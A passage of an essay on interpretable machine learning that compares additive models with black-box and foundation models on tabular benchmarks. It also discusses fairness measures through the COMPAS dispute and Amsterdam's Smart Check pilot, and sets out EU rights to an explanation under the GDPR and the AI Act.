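In 2018 the credit company FICO held a competition on data about home-equity credit lines and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes. She had competed in the contest herself, but her finding agrees with most of the broader evidence on this kind of data.

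### Where benchmarks find a cost

The usual competitors are boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The main programs are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Since about 2025, tabular foundation models have overtaken boosted trees. These are large neural networks, trained in advance on many other tables, mostly artificial, that can make predictions about a new table without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says that there is still very limited understanding of how they compute a prediction.

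Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. More recent studies refine this finding. Krishnamoorthy tested six methods on 24 real datasets. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used ten methods to identify people who had had a heart attack in a health survey of 442,067 Americans. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, included house prices and bike rentals, where the effect of the hour depends on the day.

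| Data | Measure | Understandable model | Black box | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 datasets (Krishnamoorthy) | AUROC | EBM 0.9080 | LightGBM 0.9094 | 0.0014 |
| The same 24 | AUROC | RuleFit 0.9003 | LightGBM 0.9094 | 0.0091 |
| Heart attacks (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | AUROC | EBM 0.8430 | TabICL, a foundation model, 0.8440 | 0.0010 |
| House prices (Koike) | Error | EBM 0.462 | XGBoost 0.469 | None |
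| Bike rentals (Koike) | Error | EBM 49.4 | XGBoost 40.6 | 22% more error |
| Bike rentals | Error | EBM without pairs 99.8 | XGBoost 40.6 | 146% more error |

The loss of accuracy is close to zero in several rows and large for bike rentals. Koike thinks the bike data contain strong interactions between features, which would explain why adding pairs of features halved the EBM's error. The remaining gap may come from interactions among three or more features. Koike ran these programs with default settings, so tuning could change the figures.

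Large leaderboards show a more consistent loss of accuracy. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, the best version of the EBM had an Elo rating of 1292 and the best LightGBM had 1532. By the usual Elo formula, a gap of 240 points means the EBM would beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. The average gap to the best method for each dataset was 14.4 percent for the EBM and 8.3 percent for LightGBM. With default settings, however, their ratings were almost equal (1202 and 1206), so most of LightGBM's lead in the ratings came from tuning and from combining several models.

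Foundation models have since moved further ahead. In October 2026, they took the top ten places on a leaderboard that covers 142 datasets and that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces. The leader won 83 percent of its comparisons with other methods, the best LightGBM model 53 percent, and the best linear model 25 percent. None of the 41 methods was an EBM, but EBMs already trailed tuned boosted trees in 2025, so the gap between them and the best available model has probably grown.

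*TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. For a lender with 10,000 applications, that would mean 200 to 400 fewer wrong decisions, which is a lot to give up for a simpler model. Rudin's claim that there is *often* no significant difference still holds for many datasets, but it is no longer safe to assume that a good additive model will match the best black box on every tabular dataset.

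Benchmarks also keep the data fixed, while in practice people can improve it. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the dataset, which improved performance significantly.

In the heart attack survey, the choice of features affected AUROC more than the choice of model did. Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features that could be consequences of a heart attack: a previous diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Every model's AUROC fell by about 0.05, while the best and worst of the ten models differed by only 0.0045. Many earlier studies that included such features had reported scores near 0.89.

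### Why many models are equally good

Statisticians call the collection of models that predict almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event:

{f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε}

The set of models with nearly equal accuracy is often large because the data are finite. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test cases, and the first is right on 55 of them and the second on 45. The first is then one percentage point more accurate on the test. But if we flipped a fair coin for each of the 100 cases, the chance that one side would lead by at least 10 is more than one in three, so we have little reason to prefer either model.

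Equally accurate models can treat the same people very differently. If two models each misjudge 10 percent of applicants, and never the same ones, they disagree on 20 percent of applicants. In the heart attack survey, the predictions of the boosted trees and the random forest correlated with the EBM's at 0.986 to 0.991. The foundation models' predictions correlated with the EBM's at only 0.83, although the AUROC of one of them, TabICL, was within 0.001 of the EBM's.

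Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one, to explain why accurate simple models exist in so many fields. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. She presents this as a theory, and it can fail. For bike rentals, for example, the models in the set may all be complicated.

Because different models can be equally accurate, the reason one model gives for a decision may not be the full explanation. A lender can truthfully tell an applicant that its model refused them because their debt wasn't low. But if an equally accurate model would have approved them, the refusal was partly due to the lender's choice of model. A short rule list has the same problem, since another list might be just as accurate. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable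 for the experts, but it doesn't help an applicant whom another model would have approved. A lender could at least train several good models and check how many of them refuse the same person. If they all do, the refusal is much better justified.

### Images, effort and trade secrets

Rudin's claim about structured data doesn't cover photographs and text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. She accepts that deep learning has a major advantage on images. For these she proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, and identifies a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network's output is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the comparisons are part of the calculation. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from, though harder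 to train. The comparisons make the network easier to understand than an ordinary one, but it is still much harder to understand than a rule list, because it also learns what counts as similar and the viewer can't see why it matched two patches.

Building an interpretable model can take more work. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* lists low effort among the reasons people invest in black boxes. Rudin describes a colleague who spent months trying to construct a medical score by hand before RiskSLIM helped. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, this time costs less than a flawed model would. That is a fair point, but many organizations have nobody with the right training. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. In Krishnamoorthy's tests, tuning took an average of 21 seconds for an EBM and 8 seconds for XGBoost. Once trained, the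 EBM in the heart attack study scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, and Rudin thinks only policy can solve it. A company that charges for each prediction can't easily sell three rules that anyone could copy, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model. Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy, so a score that people can game is probably a bad one. The loan formula supports her argument, because the ten points it gives for staying at one address are easy to earn and never change a decision.

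Others object to the conclusion itself. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best average results, even if it is opaque. Rudin's rule allows an opaque model when no interpretable one performs equally well. The disagreement is over the evidence that patients will do better, and the asthma case shows why a higher test score isn't enough to prove it.

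### Simple in form but too large to follow

An additive model with hundreds of curves is still additive, but nobody can keep it all in their head. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) distinguishes models that a person can work through by hand from those they can only understand part by part. Many rules or complicated interactions can move a model from the first group to the second.

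Krishnamoorthy counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect. The EBMs averaged 2,278 table entries on the real datasets, compared with 1,674 leaves for the XGBoost models. This count understates how readable EBMs can be, because a person can take in a hundred entries at a glance when they form a smooth curve. But Koike finds that the curves are often too irregular for this and have sharp local jumps that specialists can't check against what they know.

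Shorter models exist. RuleFit used 133 rules and terms on average and lost 0.009 in AUROC. Koike's own method limits each part of the model to a single smooth hill or valley over two features. With 15 such parts, its error on bike rentals was 66.0, a third higher than the EBM's and 62 percent higher than XGBoost's. On this dataset, replacing a black box with an additive model added less error than replacing that additive model with one a person could realistically check.

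## Fairness and what explanations reveal about it

The hypothetical lender's rule requires high income and low debt. It mentions neither sex nor ethnicity, but it excludes most members of any group whose incomes are mostly low. Lawyers call this discriminatory effect, or disparate impact. Discriminatory treatment occurs when a decision depends on a protected attribute or on something chosen to stand in for it, as when the St George's program added points for a non-European name.

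An examiner can often find discriminatory treatment by reading the model's formula. Reading it doesn't reveal discriminatory effects, because they depend on who applies and what their features are. To find those effects, someone has to count the decisions in each group and decide which counts should be equal.

### Measures of fairness

Suppose a court or welfare office uses a model that flags people as likely to reoffend or to have made a false claim. Let S be a person's score, F = 1 if the model flags them, and Y = 1 if the predicted event happens. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the most common group fairness measures, each of which requires one quantity to be the same in every group.

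| Measure | Quantity | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (statistical parity) | P(F = 1) | Share of the group that the model flags |
| Equal false positive rates | P(F = 1 given Y = 0) | Share flagged among people for whom the event does not happen |
| Equal false negative rates | P(F = 0 given Y = 1) | Share missed among people for whom it happens |
| Equal predictive value | P(Y = 1 given F = 1) | Share of flagged people for whom it happens |
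| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s), for every s | Share for whom it happens among people with the same score |

Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit hiring and admissions, where an organization may want or have to take similar proportions of each group, but finds them hard to justify for predicting crime. Calibration is a long-standing requirement in educational and psychological testing because it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone.

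Calibrated scores can still be quite unfair. Suppose 20 percent of each of two groups need a program with limited places, and the model has much better data on one group. It gives a fifth of that group a score of 0.6 and the rest 0.1, and it gives everybody in the other group 0.2. All these scores can be perfectly calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.5 selects nobody from the group with poor data. In a case study, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so their members are less likely to be chosen when an organization selects the highest scores.

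Group measures also ignore what happens to particular people. A court could equalize its error rates by flagging some defendants at random. Individual fairness instead requires similar people to get similar results:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, d is the difference between two people in the respects that matter, and L is the largest change in score allowed per unit of difference. Choosing d is the hard part. If two loan applicants differ only in how long they have lived at one address, whether they count as similar depends on whether length of residence is fair to consider.

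Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have got the same result if they had belonged to another group. *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a method that the researcher Helwegen based on this principle. Its example changes a person's background from non-Western to Western. If the model doesn't use background as an input, changing background alone can't affect the result. A proper test also changes whatever background would have influenced, such as income, so the tester has to know what causes what. Helwegen estimated these causal relations from data and expert knowledge.

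### Why the measures conflict

Take N people with base rate p. If the model's false negative rate is FNR, it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. If its predictive value is PPV, every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people for whom the event doesn't happen gives Chouldechova's identity for the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

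Suppose a model has a predictive value of 80 percent and misses 20 percent of true cases in each of two groups of 1,000 people with different base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

An innocent person in the group with the higher base rate is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 6.7 percent while keeping its predictive value at 80 percent would make the model miss 73 percent of that group's true cases. Letting the other group's false positive rate rise to 20 percent instead would reduce the predictive value for that group to 57 percent.

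Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. Their first condition is that the scores are correct as probabilities within each group, so that 30 percent of the people given 0.3 are true cases. The second is that true cases have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

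Suppose true cases have an average score of u in both groups, and everyone else has an average score of v. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = pu + (1 − p)v, or p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. Two groups with different base rates can both satisfy this equation only when u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but a judge couldn't use that score to tell people apart.

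Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet the conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so it still applies when a readable model replaces a black box.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this theory grew out of an argument about the COMPAS risk score. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported for the news organization ProPublica that the score was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records. They counted anyone arrested for a new offense within two years as a reoffender. COMPAS scores run from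 1 to 10, and ProPublica grouped medium and high scores (5 and above) as "higher risk".

The 7,214 people in its main comparison included 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. ProPublica stressed the measures in the first two rows below, and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, stressed those in the last two.

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
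| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Did not reoffend, among those rated higher risk | 805 of 2,174 (37%) | 349 of 854 (41%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated low risk | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

The same 805 and 349 people appear in the first and third rows, but with different denominators. ProPublica confused the two rates in its public reply to the company, writing that COMPAS had misclassified 45 percent of Black higher-risk defendants. The correct figure for that group is 37 percent.

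Northpointe argued that the score was unbiased because it was about equally predictive for both groups, and that unequal error rates follow naturally when groups have different distributions of scores. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's new name, Equivant, attributes "a false conclusion of racial bias" to statistical errors. The predictive value is more useful to a judge, who sees the score but doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from a defendant's.

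Chouldechova's identity supports Northpointe on the arithmetic. The base rates in the data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as it did for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27 percent, still far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. Chouldechova found that the gap also persisted at the stricter cutoff that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

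ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* makes two further arguments. The first uses likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders flagged by the share of non-reoffenders flagged. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and the response treats it as independent of base rates. But the odds that a flagged person reoffends equal the group's base odds multiplied by this ratio. When base rates differ, equal predictive values therefore require unequal ratios, so the first argument repeats the original disagreement. The second argument is that white defendants with higher scores were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with higher scores, but ProPublica's own figures are 59 percent for white defendants and 63 percent for Black defendants.

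ProPublica's regression is harder to dismiss. In it, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher risk score than white defendants of the same age and sex who had similar criminal records and the same reoffending outcome after two years. COMPAS also uses many questionnaire answers that the regression left out, and these could explain the difference. Even if they do, they may not justify a higher score.

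Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalyzed the data using psychology's standards for test bias. White and Black defendants had similar rearrest rates at each level of risk: 29 and 35 percent of those rated low, 53 and 56 percent of those rated medium, and 73 and 75 percent of those rated high. They worried that a mistaken charge of bias would lead policymakers to abandon tools that might be less biased than unaided judges. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the scale for people already on probation or parole. ProPublica replied that Broward County mainly used it before trial, so this objection is at least as much a criticism of the county.

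Both sides used faulty data. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it had tracked for less than two years unless they had reoffended, so its data included 998 too many reoffenders. With the correct cutoff, the base rates fall to 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, and the predictive values fall to 55 and 49 percent. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. In the corrected data, nearly half of all defendants rated higher risk were not rearrested.

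The effect of the gap in false positives depends on how a court uses the score. Suppose a court jails higher-risk defendants for 100 days and releases the rest. By Chouldechova's formula, Black defendants who would not reoffend would then spend an average of 100 × (0.448 − 0.235) ≈ 21 more days in jail than white defendants who would not. If a high score instead leads to support, as with a federal score meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, the same gap means Black defendants get more help.

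The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests. Suppose 40 percent of each of two groups reoffend, and the police arrest 90 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36 and 24 percent. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests will rate the more heavily policed group as riskier, even though both groups behave the same way. Flores and colleagues say that differences in rearrest reflect both defendants' behavior and the justice system. None of the measures in the table can separate these two causes.

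### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office could draw on this debate when it started designing Smart Check in 2019. The model would select which benefit applications to investigate. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over it in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and listed the model in the Dutch government's algorithm register.

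Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the additive model described earlier, with 15 features such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean automatic rejection.

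The first version showed how much the choice of measure matters. The figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
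| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model appears unfair to Dutch applicants in the last row and to non-Dutch applicants in the other three. The figures imply that about 60 percent of non-Dutch and 47 percent of Dutch applications were labeled as worth investigating, so the measures could not all be equal for both groups. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

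To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases carry the label "worth investigating". Weighting the cases so that, in each group, cases with that label and cases without it both count as 50 removes the link between nationality and the label. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not tried to protect.

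In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €535,000.

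More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of real cases. The threshold was therefore probably too low, which would explain the excess of flags. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The correction relied on old cases, and new applicants may have differed from them. Chance may also have played a part, since the 1,600 applications were split among several groups. The city ran Lighthouse's calculations itself and could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

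Being able to read the model did not prevent any of this. Its curves show how an extra address changes the score, but not how many addresses women have compared with men, or whose applications investigators will later find to be correct.

### Why leaving out a protected attribute isn't enough

The first Smart Check model treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly even though it had no field for nationality. A feature that carries information about a protected attribute is called a proxy, and ordinary features can be proxies without anyone intending it.

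Suppose the invented lender lowers its threshold to 60, so that an applicant with a high income and high debt gets the loan only after a long stay at one address. If 80 percent of local applicants and 30 percent of recent immigrants with that income and debt have stayed long enough, the lender approves the two groups at those rates, even though its formula doesn't include nationality.

Deleting the address would fix this example, but many features can also act as a proxy together, even if each reveals little by itself. Take a set of unrelated yes-or-no features, each true for 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. A guess about someone's group based on one feature is right 60 percent of the time. A guess based on the majority of nine features is right 73 percent of the time, and with 25 features this rises to 85 percent. A developer who inspected the features one at a time could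 reasonably judge each of them harmless.

Ignoring a protected attribute can cause unfairness. In ProPublica's data, 47.5 percent of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of the men. The same rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Developers also need the attribute to check for bias. Amsterdam, for example, needed applicants' nationality to measure and correct bias.

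### What explanations can detect

Many researchers expect explanation methods to expose unfair models. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that mention explainability also mention fairness. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that explanations strongly support fairness. One of its main examples is a study that used LIME on models predicting juvenile reoffending and found that they relied largely on static variables, which are facts a person cannot change. This reliance doesn't by itself prove unfairness, since a person's past offenses are also static.

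*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviewed such claims and sorted them into seven types. It found that the claims were often vague about which kind of fairness an explanation was supposed to help with, or promised more than the methods could deliver. The measures defined above show why the kind of fairness matters.

An explanation describes how a model gets from a person's features to an output. Error rates, predictive value and calibration also depend on what later happens to the person, which is not part of the model. Even a perfect explanation of every COMPAS score would therefore not have shown whether the false positive rates were equal. ProPublica found that they differed by comparing scores with later outcomes, without knowing the formula.

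Attributions are more useful for explaining a difference in scores once someone has found it. Because Shapley values add up to the model's output, the gap between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the gaps in their average attributions. In the example with locals and immigrants, the average scores differ by 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5 points, and all five come from the address attribution. An examiner who had noticed the gap would know which feature to question. But this works only if the examiner knows which applicants belong to which group. One immigrant's explanation would show only that a short stay lowered the score.

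In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that the natural role of explanation methods in preventing discrimination is to find these hidden links between protected and other features. The methods do this best when most of the effect comes from one recognizable proxy. If 25 features each contribute a little, their attributions will all be small and none will look suspicious. *Beyond XAI* reports a related criticism, that relying on feature attributions to find bias resembles the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use the protected attribute.

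A good explanation can also describe an unfair model. For Sovrano and colleagues, an explanation that correctly shows a model discriminating is faithful, because faithfulness means accuracy about the model. If the lender deducts 15 points for a foreign surname, an auditor needs to see an attribution of −15. A company that advertises highly faithful explanations has therefore given no evidence that its decisions are fair.

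Inaccurate explanations, like the flattering surrogates described earlier, can hide unfairness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that explanation methods that can only query a model from outside cannot reliably certify its fairness. It also argues that researchers should study the fairness of explanations separately from the fairness of decisions. Two groups could have equal approval rates while members of one get much less accurate reasons for refusal, which would make it harder for them to correct an error or reapply successfully.

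Explanations are therefore better for finding the cause of unfairness than for detecting it. Comparing groups can show that a difference exists. Explanations can then help trace its source if the examiner has data on the groups and if the features responsible are few enough to recognize.

### Whether fairness measures should settle disputes

Barenstein notes that some researchers question the value of comparing error rates between races at all. A group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within it, so they can differ even when a court applies the same standard to everyone. A court could bring the false positive rates closer together by setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants, but this would remove a discriminatory effect by treating people with the same score differently because of their race.

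That is a strong objection to making equal error rates a universal rule, but a weaker reason to ignore them. A large gap still shows who is harmed more by mistakes, and a court could respond by making those mistakes less harmful, for example by offering supervision instead of detention. The mathematics shows the trade-offs between fairness criteria but does not determine which to choose. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any of their three conditions over the others.

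In Amsterdam, critics thought this choice had come too late. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to any use of past data to judge people's future behavior, and thought no adjustment could fix that. He also warned that balancing two nationality groups would not protect smaller groups within them, such as migrant women. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates called the model disproportionate, because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. City councilor Elisabeth IJmker said that questions such as what counts as bias belong to politics and ethics and can't be reduced to a checkbox.

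Hilde Weerts makes a similar point in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, published by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. Weerts thinks it is almost impossible to prevent algorithmic discrimination completely, partly because it can be established only after it has happened. Weerts would rather address its underlying causes than optimize a model afterward.

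Supporters of measurement can point out that after stopping the Smart Check pilot, the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, noted that returning to caseworkers was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Without the measurements, the city would not have known about the bias in either Smart Check or its caseworkers' decisions, and it would have had less reason to stop the pilot.

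This makes a good case for measuring, including measuring human decisions. But it doesn't address de Zwart's question of why the city didn't build a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. The same arithmetic would apply to such a model, but a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. The city would have more reason to compare how many eligible people the model missed in each group.

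## The legal right to an explanation

A refused applicant can't check how a system treats whole groups, and can usually only ask why it reached its result in their own case. In Europe, three laws now require organizations to answer. The oldest is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

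The article doesn't mention explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) notes that the phrase "right to obtain an explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences.

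Goodman and Flaxman argued in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the GDPR would in effect give people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied a year later that the regulation contained no such right, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that lawmakers had left the explanation in the recital, and that Article 15 repeats the wording of two articles on what organizations must tell people when they collect data, before any decision exists. On their reading, the GDPR entitled people only to a general description of how the system works. The invented lender could tell every applicant "we consider income, debt and length of residence" and owe the refused applicant nothing more.

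Selbst and Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They thought information was "meaningful" only if it helped people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted there was a sharp line between explaining a system and explaining a decision. The loan formula supports this doubt, because anyone with the whole formula and their own data can calculate their score.

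The courts were slow to settle what the right to an explanation requires. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court both required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors in a decision, not how those factors had affected a particular person. France and Hungary, by contrast, wrote an explicit right to an explanation into national law.

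### SCHUFA and who makes the decision

The first major judgment was about who has to provide the explanation. A German lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers, after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but called the weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

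If SCHUFA was right, OQ had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but had no duty to explain it, and the lender, which had made the decision, didn't know how the score worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, closed this gap in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

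The judgment doesn't cover every score. If a low score almost always leads to refusal, the agency has made the decision for legal purposes. If loan officers regularly approve people with low scores after looking at their files, the agency can argue that its score was only one piece of evidence. The judgment doesn't set a percentage of refusals above which the score counts as the decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and what the explanation must contain

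The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving the customer neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor sufficient reasons why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to hand over.

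On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The description must let the person understand which of their personal data the firm used and how. This is meant to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued.

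The Court also ruled that a firm can't comply simply by handing over an algorithm or a detailed account of every step in the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a firm could instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. However, the Court said only that such information "could" be appropriate, so a firm may choose another form.

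Companies can no longer refuse an explanation just by saying that their method is secret. A firm that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may still receive less than the full method. National laws can't have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

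### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, including credit scoring, hiring, school admissions, public benefits, life and health insurance, and emergency triage.

| Provision | Who must inform | Whom | About what |
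|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | That it is using a high-risk system |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision |

A bank that buys a scoring system therefore depends on the seller for information about it. Article 86 requires the bank to give the applicant a "clear and meaningful" explanation, and Article 13 is meant to ensure that the bank knows enough to do so. The Act also requires technical documentation and human oversight.

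Article 86 applies when a decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similarly significant degree, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the final decision, so it reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR. Recital 171 narrows it somewhat, because it refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, think the SCHUFA judgment removed much of the need for a separate right. But they conclude that Article 86 must still cover something more, since lawmakers presumably intended it to have some effect. They would apply it to any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome.

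The right doesn't cover safety components of critical infrastructure, and the credit scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, and it applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere.

Another loophole arises from Article 6(3), under which a listed system isn't high-risk if, among other things, it doesn't materially influence decisions. A lender might claim that it used its scoring system only in this way and so owes no explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner would accept the exception if the provider had designed the system for such limited use, but not if a deployer invoked it afterward to avoid explaining a decision. Otherwise, the deployer could escape the duty simply by asserting that the system hadn't mattered, which is one of the things the person affected by the decision wants to find out.

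### Whether lawmakers postponed Article 86

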